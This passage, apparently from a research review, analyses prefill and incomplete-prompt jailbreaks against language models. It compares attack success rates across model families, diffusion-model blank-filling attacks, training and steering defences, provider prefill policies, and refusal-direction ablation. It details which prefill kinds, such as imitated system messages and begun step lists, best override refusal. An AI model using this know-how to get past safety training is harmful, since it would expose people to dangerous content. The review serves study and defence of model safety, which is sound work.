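Kim and colleagues emphasise that the unfinished form does worse in every row. For Llama with the template, though, the effect has practically vanished. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points, and a rate measured on 210 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points. That makes sense if the fragment sits in the user's turn, because the model then has no sentence of its own to finish. The Qwen3-4B results contradict this explanation, since the gap grows from 8 points to 23 when the template is added. Something other than grammar must be causing that increase, perhaps a trained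 habit of treating a fragment as a request to complete it.

The raw-text results are also hard to interpret because the base version of Llama usually stopped after a complete question but kept writing after an unfinished one, so its success rate rose without any refusal having to fail. Safety-trained models may also do this to some extent when they receive raw text, so part of the gap between 32.9% and 57.9% could reflect a greater tendency to write anything at all.

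### Refusals after the full stop

The finding closest to the constraint explanation is that models were more likely to begin refusing after a sentence ended. Kim and colleagues divided each reply into the text before the sentence's closing punctuation, the punctuation itself, and the text after it. Harmful content mostly came before the punctuation.

They also measured refusal distance, the number of tokens a model generates before it starts to refuse, on the assumption that those tokens are harmful. A model that completes "first boil the" with "water", adds a full stop and then declines has a refusal distance of two. The distance was longer for unfinished prompts than for complete ones, and it grew substantially when the researchers added an instruction not to end the sentence.

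These results fit the idea that a model can't easily refuse until the sentence is over, but they would also appear if the sentence boundary had no causal effect. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a full sentence, so it will usually start at a sentence boundary whatever prompted it. The added instruction also asked for a reply that keeps expanding, which encourages the model to comply as well as keeping it from reaching a full stop. Refusal distance is defined only for replies that eventually refuse, so its average leaves out the worst failures, which are the replies that never refuse.

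*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, gives more useful numbers. It separates replies that stayed harmful from those that turned into a refusal, and it compares two connecting phrases. One introduces a method, and the researchers expected it to push the model more firmly towards an answer. The other, looser phrase introduces a possible example. Both end with the same verb, so the model continues from the same grammatical point.

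| Model | Looser phrase: harmful only | Looser phrase: harmful, then refusal | Tighter phrase: harmful only | Tighter phrase: harmful, then refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 8% | 46% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3% | 7% | 4% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 39% | 5% | 41% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 12% | 12% | 30% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 32% | 15% | 32% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 49% | 7% | 70% | 3% |

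The tighter phrase led to more harmful replies in all six models. In Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and the safety-trained Llama, nearly all of the increase came from replies that later turned into refusals. In these three models, the tighter phrase seems to have delayed refusal more than it prevented it, as one would expect if the constraint lasted only until the end of the sentence.

This comes closest to testing constraint with the grammar held fixed, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers judged which phrase was more constraining without measuring it. Second, the base model's total also rose, from 56% to 73%, although it had no refusal training to override. A phrase that introduces a method may fit a how-to question better than one that introduces an example.

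### Nine ways to leave a sentence open

The later study compared nine kinds of phrase. On the open-weight models, phrases that introduced a method or opened a numbered step produced the highest attack success rates. Phrases that marked the answer as hypothetical or signalled a correction produced lower success rates than the complete questions did, so an unfinished sentence is not enough by itself to defeat refusal.

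Kim and colleagues propose that a phrase succeeds when a refusal would fit badly after it. A refusal reads naturally after "Actually" ("Actually, I can't help with that") but oddly as the first step of a procedure. They also suggest that hypothetical wording creates psychological distance and that a correction makes the model re-examine the request. No experiment in the study tests these last two ideas, so they are speculation.

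They published exact figures by phrase only for two older closed models. These are average harmfulness scores, on the same scale from 0 to 1:

| Kind of phrase | What it does | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological | introduces a method | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Attributive | cites an outside source | 0.089 | 0.035 |
| Sequential | opens a sequence | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| Instrumental | introduces a tool or means | 0.071 | 0.023 |
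| Illustrative | introduces an example | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| Structural | opens a numbered step | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| Affirmative | agrees | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| Corrective | signals a correction | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| Hypothetical | marks the answer as hypothetical | 0.052 | 0.032 |

All of these averages are low, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.25. The structural phrase, one of the two most damaging on open-weight models, has the lowest score on GPT-4o.

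A grammatical check gives an equally mixed result. The methodological, attributive and instrumental phrases stop inside a clause that the next words must complete. After the other six, a new clause can begin, and it could be a refusal. If grammar were decisive, the first three phrases should do more damage. On GPT-3.5 Turbo they do, with a mean score of 0.085 compared with 0.061 for the rest. On GPT-4o the two groups score about the same, with a mean of 0.031 for the first three and 0.033 for the rest.

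The structural phrase also did well on the open-weight models, even though any clause can grammatically follow it. It requires an instruction, so it constrains the meaning of the next words more than their grammar. But it also implies that the assistant has agreed to give instructions, and this ranking can't separate the two effects.

No one measured the entropy after these phrases. Kim and colleagues drew their categories from earlier work on attacks and acknowledge that they found no linguistic framework to base them on. They also used only one phrase of each kind, so a kind's rank may depend on the wording. The ranking suggests that it matters whether a refusal can follow naturally, but it can't show that failures increase as entropy falls.

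### Training and steering against unfinished prompts

Kim and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 unfinished harmful prompts, each followed by an immediate refusal. The prompts came from a separate collection, and each ended with a bare comma, an illustrative phrase or a methodological phrase.

Only the methodological phrase clearly improved, in both success rate and refusal distance. The other two endings stayed near their original levels, although the model had trained on them. Among phrases outside the training data, the structural one improved and most of the others became somewhat more effective. The model's behaviour improved more on complete questions than on unfinished ones.

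Kim and colleagues think the model learned to react to one distinctive phrase and missed common ones such as "for example", which are usually harmless. Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which cut off harmful answers at many different points, worked much better. Three fixed endings may have been too few for the model to learn anything general. On Qwen3-4B, the same training made refusals come sooner, but harmful replies became more frequent and the text got worse. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch with how the model tends to handle harmful requests, which is to reinterpret them safely instead of refusing.

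They also tried changing the activity of individual neurons in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B while the models were writing. They selected "termination neurons", whose activity correlated with the ends of sentences. Doubling that activity produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful replies. Quadrupling it reduced refusals again and led to unrelated text.

To find "continuation neurons", the researchers compared activity under an instruction to keep writing with activity under an instruction to stop if anything harmful came up. They kept the neurons that stood out only under the first instruction. Amplifying these neurons increased harmful replies, which supports a causal link between the tendency to continue and the failure to refuse. But it also made the model refuse fewer of both the harmless and the harmful requests in XSTest, which are ordinary, complete requests. The neurons may therefore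 affect refusal in general, with no special role in finishing sentences.

### A refusal that waited for a new sentence

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces one such failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku almost token by token. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle and asked how to make one. The model wrote out the word, began a sentence of instructions, and refused only in the next sentence, which started with "However".

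The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features contribute to a chosen token. Each feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The graphs suggest that two things delayed the refusal.

Part of the delay in refusing had nothing to do with constraint, because the model did not recognise the request at first. It assembled the word from separate letters without representing it as a whole, and features for harmful requests stayed weak even after it had written the word. They became strong only once the model had restated the request in its own answer. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb as soon as the word appeared, the model could refuse immediately.

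After the restatement, the bomb-making features were about 80% as strong as they were for a direct request, yet the model usually carried on. At that point, there was about a 5% chance that its next word would start a refusal. One verb later, about 30% of its continuations avoided giving instructions. Once it had named a specific ingredient, it was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the sentence or clause ended. The researchers checked this by examining each plausible alternative word at each position, and concluded that self-consistency and grammar heavily constrained the model.

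In the 30% of continuations, the model named a vague category and added a clause declining to say more, which suggests that grammar does not always rule out a refusal in mid-sentence. The model could do the same with tea by writing "first boil the usual liquid, which I would rather not name". This is grammatical but contains none of the usual refusal openings, so the methods described earlier for estimating refusal mass would miss it.

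The researchers also suppressed the "new sentence" features that become active after a full stop. When they held fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how it draws on earlier tokens, the model still refused but mostly left out "However". When they let attention change too, the model kept complying. The start of a new sentence therefore seems to help trigger refusal, but through a process the graphs do not show. Asking the model to omit punctuation also made the attack somewhat more effective, much as Kim and colleagues' instruction not to end the sentence lengthened refusal distance.

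All of this comes from one model and a single prompt that only partly worked. Replacing one word in the puzzle made the model likely to refuse at the point where it had previously refused about 5% of the time. The case shows that a model can be ready to refuse and still finish its sentence, but not how often that happens.

A preliminary follow-up by Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describes the opposite effect. When a user spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked a harmless question about how to detect one, the model refused, saying it did not give advice on creating explosives. Its opening words had already committed it to a refusal, so it completed the sentence with something that would warrant one. When the researchers suppressed the model's refusal features, it completed the sentence with the actual topic, bomb detection. They write that grammatical coherence "cuts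 both ways". Qi and colleagues' untrained models behaved similarly when they continued from an apology.

### Blanks with text on both sides

Readers taking Taylor's original cloze test could use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas most language models predict a word only from the text before it. Diffusion language models are closer to Taylor's readers. They start with an answer made entirely of blanks, predict every position at once, fill in a few, and repeat until no blanks are left, so the first words filled in can appear anywhere in the answer.

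An attacker can supply a harmful text with blanks in it and let such a model fill them. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, compared this with direct requests and ordinary prefills on HarmBench:

| Model | Direct request | Prefill | Text with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Dream-7B | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% |

The order in which the models filled the blanks made little difference. Across five orders, including left to right, right to left and random, success rates for texts with blanks stayed between 77% and 88%.

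Jeung and colleagues also tried a harmful text with one sentence missing. On Dream, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with every training method except their own. A refusal would be grammatical there because the gap is a whole sentence, so the pressure must come from the meaning of the surrounding text. This means the effect of the constraint again can't be separated from the effect of the content.

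#### The same phrase in different places

Diffusion models also let researchers test the same phrase at different positions in an answer. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a fixed phrase at various points in a blank 128-token answer and let the model fill in the rest. They gave safety-trained models a phrase agreeing to provide steps, and base models a refusal. The figures are attack success rates.

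| Position of the phrase | LLaDA, safety-trained, agreement | Dream, safety-trained, agreement | LLaDA base, refusal | Dream base, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| A quarter of the way in | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The phrase has the greatest effect at the start, which favours the position explanation, but position can't explain the whole effect. When the phrase was three quarters of the way in, LLaDA wrote the whole opening itself, and the attack still succeeded 29.7% of the time instead of 1.3%. In one published example, LLaDA opened with a refusal and then wrote harmful steps after the inserted phrase, as the models in Lyu and colleagues' experiment did.

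The position effect may also arise partly because a phrase that promises steps mainly affects the text after it, and less text follows when the phrase comes late.

Wang and colleagues then looked for signs of refusal while the blanks were still open. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's, a token associated with refusal was at some stage the most likely choice for one of the first 16 positions. The models wrote such a token in only 4.1% and 2.0% of those answers. In safe answers, the signal lasted for about 20 steps before the model filled the position, compared with 5 to 7 in unsafe ones. The 96% is probably too high, because the token list for Dream includes "really" and "information". Still, the difference in duration suggests that a refusal often begins to form before the rest of the text overrides it.

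#### When a diffusion model corrects itself

Repeated prediction can also protect a model. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, tested LLaDA-1.5 with an attack that adds an automatically optimised string to the request. The attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% reported in earlier work for the conventional Llama-3-8B. Words of agreement sometimes appeared in LLaDA's early predictions, but later steps often replaced them with a refusal.

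This protection mostly disappeared when the attack placed the request inside a structured task for the model to complete. On LLaDA, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 9% when the researchers kept the reworded request but removed the structured task. One likely reason is that a model can revise its own provisional words but not the structure someone else supplied. The result fits the constraint explanation well, although He and colleagues did not measure how many plausible completions the tasks allowed.

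#### Refusing inside a blank

Training can overcome strong context. Jeung and colleagues trained models to put an end-of-text marker in any blank within a harmful text. Attacks using texts with blanks then succeeded 1.3% of the time on LLaDA-8B, 3.5% on LLaDA-1.5 and 0% on Dream, compared with about 80% or more on all three after training on ordinary refusals. An end-of-text marker is about as unlikely in mid-sentence as an apology, so this is further evidence that a model can learn to stop where the context calls for a particular word.

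The new models answered every harmless request in XSTest. On longer harmless prompts that looked dangerous, LLaDA-8B answered 47.1%, down from 55.7%, while LLaDA-1.5 answered 54.3%, up from 45.7%.

A classifier can also detect harm from a model's internal activity before the model fills any blanks. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, trained one simple classifier on LLaDA-8B's internal activity over the prompt and another on its activity over the still-empty answer. Without a defence, prompts that mixed text and blanks succeeded 97.1% of the time. The prompt classifier reduced this to 63.4% and the answer classifier to 6.3%. Wang and colleagues report far lower success rates for the same attack on the same model, between 8% and 41% depending on the collection. The two teams used different judges, and Hazimeh and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts, so only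 comparisons within each study are meaningful.

The answer classifier's median score for harmful requests was above 0.99 whether LLaDA went on to refuse or comply. For harmless requests that the model refused, the median was below 0.01. The classifier therefore seems to detect harm more than an upcoming refusal. In most successful attacks, the blanks already contained information about the harm, but the model still filled them in.

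## Kinds of prefill compared across model families

Struppek and colleagues tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six developers, whereas most of the experiments so far tried only a few of each. Their results can help to show which properties of a prefill override refusal and whether those properties differ between model families. Their main dataset, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

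The kinds of prefill fall into rough groups. Five are agreements to help, for example in general terms, by naming the request, or in another language. Five more are agreements disrupted by noise, such as reversed words or stray punctuation. Three begin the answer itself. Five appeal to authority, for instance through an invented citation or an imitation of a system message (an instruction that normally comes from the model's operator). Four give a justification, and one opens with irrelevant facts. For each request, a language model without refusals wrote five variants of most kinds, while a short program produced three of the noisy kinds from agreements that named the request.

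### What the success rates count

A kind of prefill counts as successful on a request if any of its five variants satisfies both judges. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

so a kind that fails nine times out of ten would have a reported rate of 41%.

The same formula can be reversed to convert a reported rate S into a chance per attempt of 1 − (1 − S)^(1/5), which turns 73.7% into 23.4% and 19.6% into 4.3%. This assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance, which can be badly wrong. In the tests without a prefill, Kimi-K2-Thinking gave harmful answers to 14 of the 179 requests in its best group of five attempts. If attempts were independent, the total over all 115 attempts would have been about 151 requests, but it was only 16, presumably because the model answered the same few requests each time. Llama-3.1-405B's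 total rose much more, from 42 requests to 120.

Without the assumption, the average chance of success per attempt could be anywhere from a fifth of the reported rate, if exactly one of the five variants works whenever any does, to the full rate, if all five always have the same result. For a reported rate of 73.7%, the range is 15% to 74%. A measure of constraint would have to predict how often a model fails after one particular prefix, and these rates do not give that probability.

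The number of attempts can affect results more than the choice of model. On another collection, StrongREJECT, Yang and colleagues, who developed the J-Anchor defence, took one answer per request from Llama-3.1-8B without a prefill and found that 1.9% were harmful. Struppek and colleagues tested the same model on the same collection and found 47.0% in the best group of five attempts and 80.5% over 115 attempts. The two teams also used different judges and sampling settings, so the number of attempts does not explain the whole gap.

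### What the differences between kinds suggest

Struppek and colleagues averaged the rate for each kind of prefill over six large models: DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and two versions of Qwen3-Next. The table adds two properties taken from their published examples and the equivalent chance per attempt, assuming attempts are independent.

| Kind of prefill | Names the request | How it ends | Mean rate | Per attempt |
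|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agreement | no | complete sentence | 19.6% | 4.3% |
| Agreement that names the request | yes | complete sentence | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Begun continuation | yes | colon, with steps to follow | 67.3% | 20.0% |
| Invented citation | yes | colon, with stages to follow | 67.5% | 20.1% |
| Imitated system message | yes | complete sentence of agreement | 73.7% | 23.4% |

A prefill that only expresses general agreement hardly helps an attacker. Without any prefill, the best group of five attempts averaged 16.3% over the same six models. That figure is slightly high because it comes from the best of 23 groups, but the gain from general agreement is still small. Expressing agreement is therefore not enough, and neither is moving the model past its first few tokens, as the test with an unrelated prefill had already suggested.

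Naming the request in the prefill adds 27.5 percentage points while the agreement stays the same. This could be because mentioning the topic makes an answer about it more likely. The result also fits the constraint explanation, because "Sure, I can help you make tea" leaves fewer plausible continuations than "Sure, I can help you with that".

The strongest support for the constraint explanation is the comparison between a named agreement and a begun continuation. Both name the request, but "Sure, I can help you make tea." is a complete sentence, and the next one could easily start with "However". After "Here is how to make tea:", a reader expects the first step. The rate is 20.2 points higher for the begun continuation. The invented citation does just as well, although the assistant never agrees to anything in it, which suggests that announcing steps matters more than agreeing to help. But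 announcing steps also commits the writer to giving them, so the meaning of the announcement could still explain the difference.

A prefill that only claims an innocent purpose for the request is among the three least effective kinds. It names the topic, so mentioning the topic isn't enough to override refusal. Because it neither agrees to the request nor begins an answer, its low success rate fits the constraint and agreement explanations equally well.

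An agreement with its words reversed also ranks in the bottom three, and the other heavily disrupted prefills do poorly too. All of these are at least as long in tokens as the intact agreement, which counts against the position explanation. But scrambling removes both meaning and predictability, so it can't show which of them made the intact agreement effective.

The constraint explanation does not easily account for the results of the imitated system message, the most successful kind of prefill. In the published example, it ends with the same sort of agreement that has a success rate of only 47.1% by itself. The false instruction before the agreement adds 26.6 points, but it does not make a refusal any less natural after the last sentence. The instruction may make compliance as a whole more predictable, but the entropy of the next word would probably not reflect that.

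A partial continuation, which breaks off mid-clause, also does worse on average than a full one that ends with a colon. If the constraint were purely grammatical, the partial version would do better, because it leaves less grammatical room for a refusal.

The third awkward case is a prefill that starts a piece of code for the model to complete. Code has strict rules about what can come next, yet Struppek and colleagues list this kind among those that generally have low success rates. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the model refused. It might have completed the code with something too vague to count as help, and the scrambled prefills could have led to nonsense. The study doesn't report refusals separately.

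These comparisons rely on judging by eye how constraining each prefill is, since no one measured the entropy after it. The researchers leave a systematic analysis of prefill length and structure to future work. Their tests on harmless mathematics problems give rough evidence, but only from one model. GPT-OSS-120B solves 96.2% of one collection when it can reason first. When the researchers made it skip its reasoning and prefilled the answer, accuracy fell by 37.7 points with an invented citation, 33.9 with a begun continuation and 17.4 with an imitated system message. The citation and the continuation may commit the model more firmly to answering at once, which would make them more constraining than the system message, even though they override refusal slightly less often. In the two Qwen3-Next models, most kinds of prefill had little effect on the same problems.

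### Size and safety training

The next table shows ClearHarm results for some of the largest models. The columns for five attempts compare the best kind of prefill with the best group of attempts without a prefill.

| Model | No prefill, 5 attempts | Best kind, 5 attempts | No prefill, 115 attempts | All kinds, 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
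| Llama-3.1-405B | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning prefilled | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |

A model's refusal rate without a prefill is a poor predictor of its refusal rate with one. Kimi-K2-Thinking refuses far more reliably than DeepSeek-R1 when there is no prefill, but the most effective kind of prefill succeeds on more than 90% of requests in both models.

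Struppek and colleagues conclude that size alone gives no protection. They base this mainly on the rates over all 115 attempts, which are so close to 100% in most models that they could hide real differences. The rates for the best kind are more informative, and in the Llama 3.1 models they support the same conclusion:

| Llama 3.1 | Safety-trained, no prefill | Safety-trained, best kind | Base model, no prefill | Base model, best kind |
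|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 67.0% | 93.3% | 42.5% | 88.3% |
| 70B | 36.3% | 93.3% | 47.5% | 89.4% |
| 405B | 23.5% | 91.1% | 53.6% | 89.9% |

Without a prefill, the larger safety-trained models refuse much more often than the base models, but the most effective prefill almost eliminates this difference.

A prefill also raises the base models' rates by 36 to 46 points, although they have no trained refusal to override. Base models often fail to give a usable answer to a bare question, as Kim and colleagues saw with complete questions, and a prefill starts them on the right kind of text. Some of the rise in the safety-trained models could also come from this help with answering, rather than from a loss of refusal. Comparing each model with its own base version would help to separate the two effects.

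Size has a less regular effect in the Qwen family. In the reasoning versions of Qwen3-2507, the rate for the best kind of prefill rises with size, from 25.7% at 4 billion parameters to 43.0% at 235 billion. In the original Qwen3 series, with the prefill placed in the reasoning, the rate is 55.3% at 14 billion, 53.1% at 30 billion and 81.6% at 32 billion.

Struppek and colleagues suggest that the 30-billion model may owe its lower rate to its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token. But the 14-billion model has about as low a rate without that design. When the models skip their reasoning, the gap between the 30- and 32-billion versions shrinks to 4.5 points (86.6% and 91.1%). The difference therefore seems to depend more on how the models reason than on their architecture.

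Success rates also don't measure the quality of the answers. The researchers compared prefilled models with versions whose parameters had been edited to remove refusals, and had GPT-5.2 judge which harmful answers were clearer and more complete. GPT-5.2 chose the prefilled model's answers in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited versions' answers in 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A successful prefill in Qwen3-Next therefore often produces a less clear and complete answer than the model could give.

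### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before its final answer, so an attacker can place the prefill in either part. Struppek and colleagues mainly placed it at the start of the reasoning. In successful attacks on the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, nearly all the harmful text appeared in the reasoning, often as orderly steps or working code. The model then often refused in its final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes, since anyone running the model can read its reasoning.

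The pattern resembles a model finishing a harmful sentence and refusing after the full stop. Here the refusal comes after the reasoning stage ends, and it can follow a much longer harmful passage. Refusal also returned when the defence by Zhang and colleagues opened a new turn.

GPT-OSS responds differently. When the prefill is in its reasoning, it usually explains briefly why the request is not allowed and then refuses. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer instead, at least one kind of prefill succeeded on 99% or more of the requests. The model's resistance therefore depends on being able to reason about the request before answering.

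Skipping the reasoning has the opposite effect in DeepSeek-R1, where the rate for the best kind of prefill falls from 96.1% to 66.5%. Even without a prefill, the rate falls from 53.6% to 7.8%, so much of this model's harmful text evidently comes from its reasoning. Qwen3-14B is more like GPT-OSS, and its rate rises from 55.3% to 89.4% when it skips the reasoning. The newer Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models mostly reason even when instructed not to. Trying to switch off reasoning in an experiment could therefore make one model family look safer, make another look more vulnerable, and leave a third unchanged.

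The apparent resistance of Qwen3-Next Thinking also depends heavily on the scoring. Its rate of 32.4% counts only replies that both judges rated as harmful enough. With one judge at a time, the most effective kind of prefill reaches 87.7% or 97.2%, depending on the judge. For DeepSeek-R1, all three figures are between 96% and 100%, so requiring agreement lowers the rate much more in some families than in others. Perhaps harmful ideas mixed with deliberation are harder to judge than a plain list of instructions. By the scores of one judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Qwen3-Next Thinking is slightly more vulnerable than GLM-4.7, but its rate is less than half of GLM-4.7's when both judges must agree.

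### One curve or several

Suppose that one score captured how strongly each prefill constrains the next words, and that refusal failed more often as this score rose in every model family. The prefills would then rank in the same order of effectiveness in every family. The failure curves could still differ in steepness, and in height because some families refuse more readily.

The ranking of prefill kinds differs between models. Agreement in another language is especially effective on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking. The partial continuation is the most effective kind on GPT-OSS-120B when the model skips its reasoning, but it isn't among the top three on average. Small changes in rank are weak evidence of a real difference, because a rate of 70% measured on 179 requests has a standard error of about 3.4 points. However, Struppek and colleagues found that some kinds worked only against particular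 models, which chance is unlikely to explain.

Tailoring a prefill to one model can make it more effective. Prefills that imitated Qwen3-Next Thinking's usual way of reasoning about a request had a success rate of 54.8% on that model, compared with 32.4% for the best general kind. Such a prefill may be highly constraining for the model whose style it copies, because training has made the usual next steps very probable, but it would not especially constrain a human reader or a model with different habits.

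One way to keep the constraint explanation is therefore to measure constraint separately for each family, using a reference model with the same habits. Human cloze norms, or a single reference model for all families, could not capture such a difference. If the order of the prefills still varied between families, constraint would not be the only property that matters. The success of the imitated system message is already a hint that apparent permission has a separate effect.

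Models also differ in how readily they abandon prefilled text, even when it is harmless. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as independent and blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer to seven rephrasings, then prefilled an argument for one side, usually cut off mid-sentence. These choices don't involve refusal training, so a return to the model's own preference reflects a more general resistance to the prefill.

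When the prefill imitated reasoning for the side Claude Opus 4.5 did not prefer, the model moved back toward its own preference 48.6% of the time. All eight models with enough stable preferences to test resisted the prefill much more often when it contradicted their preference than when it supported it.

Resisting a prefill had little correlation (0.08) with recognising that someone else had written it. When the prefill was the start of a direct answer, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised it as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it resisted the prefill without recognising it as foreign. Some of the differences between families under attack may come from a general tendency to follow supplied openings and not from refusal training. Harmless prefills would be a useful control because they could show how strongly each model follows an opening when it has no reason to refuse.

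### Newer models

Two newer small models are better at refusing requests but no better at resisting prefills. Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B alongside the older Llama-3.1-8B before applying their defence. They generated one answer to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, always choosing the most likely token, so the resulting rates are closer to a failure rate per prefix.

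| Model | No prefill | One fixed short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 77.3% | 91.7% |

The newer models gave no harmful answers to direct requests, but they failed more often than Llama after the same short prefill. The ranking was the same on two other sets of requests. Failure rates differed between families by up to 17.5 points after the short prefill but by less than two after the long one. Differences in training may have little effect after a long harmful text, although the gap may also be small because the rates are approaching their ceiling. The researchers turned off reasoning in Qwen3.5-4B, and the results for GPT-OSS and Qwen3-14B suggest that this could have made it more vulnerable.

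### Who can prefill an answer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, but whether a model on a company's servers allows this depends on the company and the model. Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its most capable public model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request with a prefilled answer returns an error on both models, as it already did on Claude Fable 5.1. The company advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

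With Claude Fable 5.2, a request also fails by default if someone edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model wrote after that message. This makes it harder to combine the model's own reasoning with an invented history.

Older Claude models accepted prefills, but they are disappearing. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to retire from its own service on November 30, 2026.

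The most detailed account of prefilling on other companies' services comes from Kien Do, a developer at TrendAI, which sells software that scans models for such weaknesses. According to the account, OpenAI's own service and Amazon Bedrock block prefilling, while support on Google's Vertex AI depends on the model. It quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company had no plans to allow prefilling because it gets around some of the safety training. Microsoft's Azure service accepted prefill requests when TrendAI sent them through a proxy.

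However, a service can accept such a request without continuing the text. In one of the published GPT-4o examples, the prefill had already opened a data structure, but the reply began a new one with a different field name. The service may have closed the supplied turn and started another, so that the model was never partway through its own answer. The low success rate for GPT-4o, 1.4% of 420 attempts, would then be weak evidence of how well it resists a real prefill.

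In the same tests, the rates were 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 3.3% for Qwen3-32B. Struppek and colleagues reported 81.6% for the most effective kind of prefill on Qwen3-32B, but they used different requests and allowed five attempts at each. Do's figures are averages over single attempts of 14 types, many of which combined a prefill with other tricks.

Researchers can still prefill many models through services that host models from many developers. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills on one such service, OpenRouter. With the newest Claude models, outside researchers can put a constraining text in the user's message but not in the answer, so they can't test how these models behave when refusing would interrupt their own sentence.

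## Continuation and refusal inside the network

When a model continues a harmful answer, it may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or it may have detected the harm and continued anyway. The reply can look the same in both cases. The constraint explanation assumes that the text overrides a tendency to refuse. If a prefill kept the model from detecting harm, there would be no such tendency to override.

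Researchers study continuation and refusal inside a model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each prediction. A model processes text in layers. It holds a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token, and each layer adjusts these vectors. The final vector at the latest token determines the probabilities for the next token. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that appears often below, has 12 attention heads in each of its 28 layers.

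A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these vectors, for instance to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of two requests, one for steps to build a bomb and one for steps to build a cake. The researcher runs the model on both, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the start of the reply changes from "I" (as in "I am sorry") to "Here".

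### The refusal direction

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that one direction among these vectors could switch refusal on or off in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They calculated r at many layers and positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best. If x is the vector at some token and r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the operation

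x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

removes the part of x that lies along r. Applied at every layer and token, it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r at a single layer had the opposite effect and made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, asked for the physical benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous.

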